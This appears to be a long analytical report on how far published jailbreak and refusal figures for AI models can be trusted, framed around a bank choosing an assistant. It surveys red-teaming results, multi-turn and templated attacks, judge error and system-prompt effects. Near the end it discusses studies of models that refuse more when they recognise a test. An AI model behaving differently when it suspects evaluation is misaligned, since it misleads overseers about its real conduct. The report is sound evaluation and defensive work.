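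FAR.AI used attacks that were fixed in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) also tested attackers who could change their approach during a conversation. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells security products and benefits commercially if companies conclude that models need more protection. That is a reason to check their method carefully, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

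They sent 2,006 single adversarial messages to each of 15 closed models, which the public can use but not download. They also analysed 6,986 attacks made in longer conversations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

| Model | Single message (%) | Conversation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
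| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

GPT-5.4 was almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 in single-message tests, but it gave way more than twice as often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite did badly on single messages but had the best conversation result of all 15 models.

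The fall for Nova 2 Lite is odd, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, and so should succeed at least as often. The two tests probably differed in the difficulty of their requests or attacks, which may also explain part of the rise for other models.

Cisco's margins of error for the conversation results are also probably too narrow. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. Attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together, but Cisco calculated the margins as if they were independent.

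OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.4 are similar to Cisco's single-message result. In the July card, GPT-5.4 failed 0% to 7% of OpenAI's difficult conversations in seven of the eight categories, and 17% in the gore category. Cisco's figure was about 3%. The results agree only loosely, because OpenAI drew its conversations from real use while Cisco's messages were all adversarial. The comparison gives a deployer no reason to doubt the card's figures, but it doesn't confirm them.

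Cisco's results also support a pattern in that card, where the cheaper GPT-5.6 models often scored higher than Sol. In Cisco's conversations, about 12% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 Mini and 13% against GPT-5.4 Nano, about half the rate for the full GPT-5.4.

The figures for Grok 4.1 are much further apart. xAI reported that the model answered between 0% and 2% of harmful requests with a jailbreak added, while Cisco's single-message attacks succeeded 24% to 34% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast. The model did slightly worse with reasoning on in xAI's tests, but reasoning halved the attacks' success rate in Cisco's conversations.

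This does not prove that xAI's figures were wrong, for two reasons. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast are related but different models. Also, xAI tested only requests that break its own safety policy, whereas Cisco's messages covered profanity and specialised advice, some of which xAI may allow its models to provide.

The results on specialised advice are the ones relevant to the bank. Cisco's single messages on that subject succeeded 23% of the time across the 15 models, the third-highest rate for any type of content.

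### Attempts and attackers

Gray Swan, which supplied attacks for OpenAI's September card, publishes results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Two of the tracker's benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
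| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These figures are the most similar in type to OpenAI's multi-turn test results. But a deployer can't use one to check the other, because the attacks and judges differ and OpenAI ran its test without filters.

At these rates, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra on chemistry after about 50 attempts and Gemini 4 Neon after about 12.

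Gray Swan's score of 1.4% is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance had weakened during development, because the score is for the finished model. Checking whether OpenAI fully restored that resistance would require GPT-6 Astra's score on the same benchmark.

In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, which ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a group of models and broke them 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, but they did so more than 130 times each on average. The 2.8% therefore describes neither the typical participant, who never succeeded, nor the skilled ones.

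The outside testers FAR.AI, Cisco and Gray Swan each compared an OpenAI model with a Google model from about the same time and found the OpenAI model harder to jailbreak. They used different methods on different generations of models, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain the pattern. A bank could give this kind of agreement more weight than any exact figure, but it would still need to test the model it planned to use.

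### Counting harmless requests too

A model could do well on all of these attack success rates by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to correct for this in its Safety Index, which it describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because the harms are severe.

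If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of a score and answering harmless ones for one-third, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score about 93, though OpenAI's main measure in the July card would have ranked the first model higher.

A developer's refusal score and a model's place in the index can therefore differ even when both are correct. But the index combines five sets of tests, and Artificial Analysis built only one of them to try common adversarial techniques, so a model's overall score doesn't show how much rewording weakens its refusals.

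Comparing closed and open-weight models within the index also takes some care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It left the classifiers out to imitate a determined attacker, since anyone who downloads a model can do the same. The index may therefore make an open-weight model look weaker than it would be in use at a bank that runs it behind the bank's own filters.

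Like OpenAI's refusal table, the index is little help with the bank's rule on investment advice. It focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, and leaves out subjects where the right answer depends on judgment.

### Government tests measured in hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models with most leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies reported that the institute had jailbroken every leading system it tested. The time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. At one point, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

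The institute's 100% success and FAR.AI's two zeros are compatible. FAR.AI sent a fixed list of attacks, whereas the institute reported how long it took to find an attack that worked, and it tested earlier models, including GPT-5. They also define "universal" differently. For Davies, a universal jailbreak is a method that consistently gets accurate, harmful information through a process needing many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it reaches a set score on a group of separate requests.

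Both did find that biology was harder to attack than most other subjects. Developers have put particular effort into safeguards there, so a model's resistance in biology may not extend to less closely guarded subjects. Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the improvements to developers' work on safeguards, which is consistent with FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests, where some very capable models did poorly.

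When a developer's document agrees with a government test, the agreement may not be fully independent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested Anthropic's models before release. The UK institute had access to an early snapshot of one model. The outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which it could reproduce and compare with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. This is a sensible way to find and fix problems, but it means that Anthropic had seen outside findings before the final documents appeared. Some of the outside results may also describe a version that the public never used.

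### Predicting a model's weakness from a few answers

Few deployers can run thousands of test messages on every model they consider. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to predict full test results from a few answers. They had the responses of 79 models to 2,622 messages, most of them adversarial, and knew how often each model had been jailbroken.

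The researchers' method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models that answer the same questions in similar ways end up close together on a kind of map. To predict a new model's attack success rate, they combined the rates of its neighbours with its own rate on the few messages it had answered. In each of 200 trials, they used 50 models to build the predictor and the other 29 to test it.

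The best version predicted the full attack success rate from five messages, with an average error of about 11 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a very weak model from a strong one, but not to choose between two good ones. Even with five messages, the combined method did better than assuming that a new model would resemble others from the same developer.

The researchers also tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models. They used a score that is higher when a method finds these models without flagging others. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten messages and 0.94 with 50.

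With 50 messages, counting the jailbreaks among the new model's own answers worked almost as well as the map, which scored 0.94. The map helped most with five messages or fewer, when a direct count is too noisy. Harmless messages were about as useful for building the map as a typical category of harmful ones, so a deployer could learn something about a model's resistance to jailbreaks without sending it anything dangerous.

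Helm and colleagues predicted results on the same pool of attacks they had used to measure the other models. A good prediction therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to a new kind of attack. The prediction is also an average, so it could miss a universal jailbreak. The models were mostly from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the two judges counted almost any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, although its results correlated well with an AI judge's.

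The researchers repeated the exercise with one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 100 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before users write to it. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% when only these instructions changed. The method could still identify the weakest configurations, with a score of 0.73 after ten messages and 0.86 after 50. A bank could use it to screen drafts of its instructions before paying for a full test of the best ones.

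## How precise is a published refusal rate?

Maple and colleagues reported that 1.56% of responses to plain requests about violent crimes were unsafe, which is only three responses out of 192. One more unsafe response would have raised the rate to 2.08%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.04%.

### Small samples

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The simplest formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For three in 192 this gives 1.56% plus or minus 1.75 points, so the lower end is below zero. Wilson's method copes better with small counts. It keeps every possible true rate *r* for which

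|0.0156 − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/192)

These rates run from about 0.5% to 4.5%, so the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because it assumes 192 independent responses. MLCommons sent the same 24 requests to all eight models, and a request that gets an unsafe response from one model is more likely to get one from another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Assuming a correlation of 0.2, the 192 responses would be equivalent to 80 independent ones, and the interval would run from 0.3% to 7.2%.

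A deployer interested in one model has only that model's 24 responses as evidence. A model with a true unsafe-response rate of 10% would still give 24 safe responses about 8% of the time.

A perfect score therefore needs an interval too. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a perfect score. This is roughly 3/*n*, or about 12% for 24 trials and 1% for 300. Suppose the bank's assistant declines to recommend a fund in all 300 of its test requests, and customers then make 20,000 such requests in a year. If its true failure rate were 1%, the assistant would recommend a fund in about 200 of them.

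Comparing two good models takes even more data. If a model refuses 97 of 100 requests, its true refusal rate could be from about 91.5% to 99%. The bank would have to send each model about 760 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 97% and 99%.

These intervals account only for chance variation. MLCommons did not draw its requests at random from everything people might ask about violent crime, so even a perfectly precise rate would describe only requests like the 24 it chose.

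### Trying again

MLCommons sent each plain request to each model once, but a user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, this comes to 63%.

The calculation is correct for a single request, but testers usually publish an average over many requests, some much harder than others. Here are four ways 100 requests could average a 1% success rate per attempt.

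| Success rate per attempt | Requests expected to succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63 |
| 2% for 50 requests, 0% for the rest | 43 |
| 10% for 10 requests, 0% for the rest | 10 |
| 100% for one request, 0% for the rest | 1 |

Repeating a request doesn't help if it never works, and adds little if it nearly always works, because the first attempt has usually succeeded. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives the highest possible answer, and the true one is lower whenever requests differ in difficulty. A tester who sends each request once can't tell these four cases apart.

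In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. They left the temperature, which controls how much replies vary, at their software's default of 0.8. After one attempt per request, none of their three judges had counted any response as a success. After 100 attempts, one judge had counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

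These results are compatible. If every attempt had a 0.7% chance of success, we would expect half of the requests to succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. At that rate, sending each of the 50 requests once would still have a 71% chance of producing no successes.

Zhou and colleagues saw no such effect when they repeated their requests, but they had set the models to vary their responses as little as possible. A model card that gives a refusal rate without the temperature omits a setting that could change the rate.

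For the same reason, a tester who tries 100 reworded versions of a request should also send the original 100 times. Otherwise, some of the successes may come from the extra attempts rather than the rewording.

Attack success rates also differ in what they count. Suppose the bank sends 100 requests ten times each and gets 30 fund recommendations, each in response to a different request. MLCommons counts responses, so it would report a rate of 3%. Nguyen and colleagues count requests with at least one success, so they would report 30%.

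### What counts as a success

The other two judges in the repeated-request experiment gave much higher figures, 80% and 100%. The judge that gave 100% checked only whether a response contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Some responses without such a phrase were incoherent text that included words from the request. The judge that gave 50% was an AI model, Qwen3 30B, using StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions. It scored each response on whether it was a refusal, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

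Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger difference for requests translated into less widely used languages. Across three models, this attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the phrase list but on 2.7% according to Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A phrase list can also make a model look safer than it is, because a reply that apologises and then names a fund would count as a refusal.

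Which judge was stricter depended on the attack, so no single correction would convert one judge's figures into the other's. The judge that gave 80%, a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses, counted no successes for an attack using fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 counted successes on 37.3% of the same requests. For the translation attack, the classifier counted more successes than Qwen3, at 62.7%.

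### When correcting for the judge fails

Even when everyone agrees on the definition, a judge can misapply it. When MLCommons compared its judge with human labels, the judge had missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons accepted a high rate of false alarms to keep missed unsafe responses low.

With both error rates, it should be possible to work back from the observed rate to the true one. If a share *a* of responses is truly unsafe, the judge flags 83.6% of that share and 37.9% of the rest:

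observed rate = 0.836*a* + 0.379(1 − *a*)

Rearranging gives

*a* = (observed rate − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379)

For the 18.65% that MLCommons observed on reworded requests, *a* is −0.1925/0.457, or about −42%.

A negative share is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe-response rate of at least 37.9%, even for a model that was always safe. MLCommons' judge reported less than half that rate, and only 35.7% even for role-play and templates, the most successful group of attacks. The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't hold for the whole benchmark.

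The labelled set contained 859 responses from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems. It may have had a larger share of borderline responses than the full benchmark, where many responses could be short refusals that are easy to judge. The labels are also imperfect. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect), but one person labelled the rest.

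We don't have error rates for the full benchmark, so we can only try plausible ones. In the next table, the share of missed unsafe responses stays at 16.4% while the false alarm rate varies.

| Safe responses wrongly flagged (assumed) | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, reworded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 |

The rates are very uncertain. The true rate on plain requests could be 13% or close to zero, depending on the assumption. The gap between plain and reworded requests changes much less, because a judge with the same error rate on both adds false alarms to both. On these assumptions, judge error makes the gap look smaller than it is.

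But the judge may make errors at different rates on responses to plain and reworded requests. Maple and colleagues write that responses to jailbreaks are harder to assess than responses to plain requests. If the judge wrongly flagged about 9% of safe responses to reworded requests and none of the safe responses to plain ones, its errors would account for the whole average gap of 7.57 points. Judge error is less likely to explain the gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models, because that would require a much bigger difference in error rates.

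The order of the models should also be fairly reliable if the judge has the same error rates for all of them. MLCommons relies on this when it grades each system by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference system, but the ratios are less reliable than the order. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference system and 15% for another system. The ratio is 3, which would give the second system a grade of Poor. If the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates will be about 13.7% and 21.0%. The second system still looks worse than the reference, but the ratio falls to 1.5 and the grade rises to Fair.

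### How good are judges in general?

Two other studies in 2026 tested judges against human labels and reached very different conclusions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges that researchers often use. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On 400 labelled responses, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of tests, agreed with people 88.3% of the time.

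*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's, against 6,642 human labels. On a set where half of the responses were harmful, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

The choice of responses may explain much of this disagreement. To save effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the set. The set is a good test of difficult cases but a poor guide to accuracy over a whole benchmark, which also includes many obvious refusals. Mu's sets were easier, but they were also small and entirely in English. The developers of JADES had built one of the two sets, although JADES also came first on the other.

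A judge can also get the total nearly right while making many mistakes about individual responses. Mu's second set contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Going by its published scores, JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85 responses, which would give an attack success rate of 26% instead of 22%. But 30 of the 85 were false alarms, and the judge missed 18 real jailbreaks. A deployer could use such a judge to estimate a rough overall rate, but its list of failures would be an unreliable guide to what to fix.

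Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, will flag at least one of 50 safe responses about 39.5% of the time. If one flagged response in 50 attempts counts as a failure, a model that never responded unsafely would appear to fail on about two requests in five.

Some attacks make this worse by generating many responses and using a judge to pick the most harmful. One such attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an unusually large share of the attack's apparent successes were false alarms. The paper suggests multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. If only half are, a reported 80% becomes 40%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses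 that the judge missed.

### One attack, many settings

A named attack usually has settings, such as how many times the attacker revises a request. Testers often publish the result for the most successful combination of settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this leaves out. They tested two families of attack on 100 harmful requests. In the first, another model revises the request in response to the target's replies, and they tried nine combinations of settings. In the second, the attacker encodes the text, and they tried 36 combinations.

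| Attack and model | Average combination | Best combination | At least one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Revision, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column is the share of requests on which at least one combination worked. It is 18 to 33 points higher than the share for the best single combination, because different combinations worked on different requests. A developer that fixed only the failures found with the best combination would leave many others in place.

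The best combination of settings also poorly predicts what an attacker will typically achieve. For the encoding attack on Mistral 7B, it succeeded five times as often as the average combination. An attacker who picked settings at random would usually do much worse than the headline figure, but one who tried them all would do better.

Part of the increase in the last column may come from repetition alone, because trying 36 combinations means making 36 attempts at each request. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, it would count a success on about 30% of the requests for which all 36 responses were safe. Running the best combination 36 times would show how much the variety of settings adds.

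Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues first gave a rewriting attack up to 25 attempts per request and a fictional-scenario attack only one, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five attempts, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. They had also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the limit on attempts may not explain the whole reversal. If a model card names an attack but doesn't say how the developer ran it, readers have little basis for comparing the result with anyone else's.

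### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some testers make the test repeatable by setting the model to always choose the most probable token. Each request then produces only one response, so the test doesn't measure how likely other responses were.

Models with the same attack success rate can differ in how likely they are to give harmful responses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. All four had an attack success rate of 0% when the most probable token was chosen every time. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those that an AI judge considered harmful. The total was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral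 7B.

The estimates cover only the first eight tokens of each response and at most two choices for each token. They can therefore misjudge a response that starts to comply and then stops, or one that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later. To check the method, the researchers generated 100 full responses to each of 540 reworded requests per model and had a different judge assess them. Requests with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The method is useful for comparing requests, but an estimate of 0.211 doesn't mean that exactly 21.1% of full responses would be harmful.

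Kapoor and colleagues also put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest estimate for each request.

| Model | Estimate, plain requests | Highest estimate, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |

On plain requests, the Qwen models looked almost as safe as Llama and much safer than Mistral, but with the templates they had the highest estimates of the four. So even a much more sensitive measurement on plain requests would have been a poor guide to how these models respond to reworded ones. Four models are too few to show a general pattern, but the result is consistent with MLCommons' comparison of hazards.

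Deployers often can't make such estimates, because the method requires token probabilities. But they can send the same request many times at the temperature they plan to use. If Mistral's true rate were near one in five, 20 attempts would almost certainly reveal it.

### Do models refuse more when they recognise a test?

The calculations so far assume that a model responds to a test request as it would to the same request from a user. Reasoning models sometimes mention, before they answer, that a request looks like a test. If they refuse more often as a result, a larger sample or a better judge won't correct the published rate.

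In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) looked for this pattern in Qwen3 32B. They chose 55 harmful requests that often led the model to mention a test, and collected 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it did not mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities (such as following instructions), and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

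Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If mentioning a test caused all of the additional refusals, the rate without such mentions would have been 34.7%, ten points lower. The true effect may well be smaller, because more blatantly harmful requests could be both more likely to look like tests and more likely to be refused. The researchers also chose the requests where the problem was likely to be greatest.

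To find out whether the mentions caused refusals, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning and let it continue. The sentences changed how often the model complied, but the paper contradicts itself on which kind increased compliance and which reduced it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such sentences can affect compliance than of the direction of the effect.

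Researchers have tried to stop models from recognising tests by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies recognition, and found that refusals fell. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the models had been refusing because they recognised the test. In the reasoning model QwQ 32B, suppressing this activity reduced refusals even in responses where the model had not mentioned a test. The mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall, and about half came from a part of the same activity that promotes refusal directly.

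A developer that suppresses test recognition before measuring refusals may therefore partly disable the refusals too, and get a lower rate than real users would see. But the small effect of the mentions doesn't prove that recognition is harmless, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

The problem may also change with further training. Feng and colleagues examined three successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model. The first two mentioned tests about equally often, but the third, which had also undergone reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), did so much more often. Two versions with the same refusal rate on a benchmark could therefore refuse at different rates in ordinary use.

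If a model recognises that it is being tested, this could distort the Resilience Gap in either direction. A famous jailbreak template may be easier to recognise as a test than a plain question, and the model would then refuse more of the reworded requests, making the gap look too small. The gap would look too large if the plain requests looked more like a standard benchmark. To measure the effect, a tester would need to present the same plain and reworded requests both in an obvious test and among realistic customer messages, and use the same judge for all the responses.

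## Does the card describe the system a deployer runs, and how can the deployer check?

Even a precise refusal rate may tell the bank little about its own assistant, because the developer tested a different system. By the time a customer writes to the assistant, any of these may have changed:

- the version of the model
- the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
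- the precision of the weights, if the bank compresses them to run on cheaper hardware
- the weights themselves, if the bank fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples)
- the filters on incoming and outgoing messages
- the tools the model can use, such as an account lookup
- the length of the conversation before the request

Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The system a deployer runs can differ from the one the card describes, and the evidence on how these differences affect refusals is strongest for the system prompt.

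### An ordinary system prompt can weaken refusals

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested 50 harmful requests on seven open-weight models, using three published jailbreak methods. They prepared each attack against a model in its default state, then sent the same text to that model under five system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality, such as outgoing or anxious, and none was meant to affect safety.

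The largest change was in Llama 2 7B. An attack succeeded on 1 of the 50 requests by default, but on 29 when the system prompt described a conscientious person, even though that prompt instructed the model to be cautious and consider the consequences of its actions. But with a different attack, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% when the prompt described an agreeable person.

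In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five prompts raised the attack's success rate. Some of these rises were small. In 11 of the 18, the largest rise was 8 percentage points or less, which is at most four requests. In the other seven, it was between 10 and 56 points.

Without a jailbreak, every model refused every harmful request under every system prompt. A deployer that tested its system prompt only with plain requests would therefore have seen no difference between a prompt that left the model well protected against jailbreaks and one that didn't.

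Park and colleagues also tried 15 job descriptions that users had shared online, with one attack and two sizes of Llama 2. Here are five of the descriptions.

| Role in the system prompt | Attack success, Llama 2 7B | Attack success, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 2% | 14% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
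| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

All 15 roles weakened the smaller model. Eleven weakened the larger one, and three strengthened it slightly. Deployers would struggle to guess from these prompts that "data analyst" is dangerous for one model and harmless for the other, so they have to test their prompt on the model they will use.

Small edits to the system prompt can also change how often attacks succeed. When the researchers paraphrased the personality prompts, the success rate for "agreeable" rose from 6% with the original prompt to an average of 18% across its ten paraphrases, though the personalities kept the same order from most to least vulnerable. Keeping the system prompt secret may not help much. For the one attack the researchers checked, preparing it with the system prompt in place gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

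The models in this study are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the most dramatic result did not carry over to other requests. On two other collections of harmful requests, the same attack never succeeded against Llama 2 7B under any of the six conditions. Park and colleagues scored those collections with a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases, but success rates on the original requests reached 56% with that judge, so its use doesn't explain the zeros. Llama 2 13B did vary on one of the other collections, from 7% to 50%. A system prompt can therefore make a large difference, but the size of the difference in one test is a poor predictor of its size in another. Helm and colleagues also found a large difference with Gemma 3 4B, where 100 system prompts produced rates from 22% to 80%.

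### Sampling settings

In Park and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 with no system prompt increased the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 20%. Temperature and the system prompt also interact. At higher temperatures, the differences between system prompts shrank for that attack but grew for another, so a deployer can't test each setting separately and add up the effects.

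*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision changes when a tester sends the same prompt five times. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts got both a refusal and a compliant answer, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of the variation came from the judge, which accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0. Zhou and colleagues found no changes when they repeated 370 requests at a similarly low temperature. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so a deployer can't assume that temperature 0 will make its assistant consistent.

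### Versions, conversations and tools

Updating a model can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks, as OpenAI found while developing GPT-6.2. If the bank's contract lets the developer update the model without renaming it, which requests the assistant refuses could change even if the bank changes nothing.

Long conversations probably also weaken refusals. For example, GPT-5.4's refusals failed far more often in Cisco's multi-message tests than in its single-message tests. A card that reports only single-message results would be a weak guide to how an assistant behaves in half-hour conversations with customers.

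Tools give attackers another way to manipulate the model, by hiding instructions in the material it reads, as in Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools also make failures more harmful. An assistant that can place orders might buy an unsuitable fund rather than just recommend it.

### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals. Kim and Kim changed how often a model refused harmless questions with only 256 training examples. Their examples were about refusing, while a bank would more likely use transcripts of ordinary customer service, but training data that never mentions refusals can also affect them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites research from the same year in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards when the new data closely resembled the data used for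 safety training.

There is less evidence about compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Park and colleagues kept compression fixed in their experiments, so their results don't show whether a compressed copy refuses less often than the original. It would be unsafe to assume that it refuses equally often, because rounding the weights slightly changes the model's calculations, and that may be enough to change its response to a borderline request.

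### Why a downloaded model has fewer safeguards

A developer that hosts its own model can use other programs alongside it. One might screen each incoming message, another might check the reply before the user sees it, and a third might look for suspicious patterns across an account's history. These programs run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model.

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and usually some software for running them. The weights include the effects of refusal training, but the download doesn't include the developer's hosted filters or its account monitoring, which depends on the developer seeing the traffic. If a bank runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the bank will notice that one customer has rephrased the same question 60 times.

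Such filters may help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model by itself had done badly against OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks. A bank that read about the hosted service and then ran an open-weight model without filters would be relying on protections it didn't have.

A hosted model doesn't necessarily have the same protections either. A developer may use one set of filters in its own chatbot and another in the service it sells to businesses, and a cloud company that hosts the model may use its own. The bank needs to ask which filters apply to the service it is buying.

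### An added filter has the same problem

The bank could add a guardrail model, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Several companies publish guardrail models that anyone can download, with documents that report their accuracy. As with the assistant, the bank then has to ask whether the published results will hold for messages the developer didn't test.

Young tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections, which developers could have used in training, and 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts put a harmful aim into a professional setting, such as a corporate security review or a research project. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

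Some of these drops overstate how much worse the models got at spotting harm, because the two sets contain different mixes of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. A filter that lets nearly everything through would therefore score fairly well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it spotted harm equally well in both. Young's published totals allow an estimate of how each model did on harmful prompts alone, but only as a range, because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

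| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
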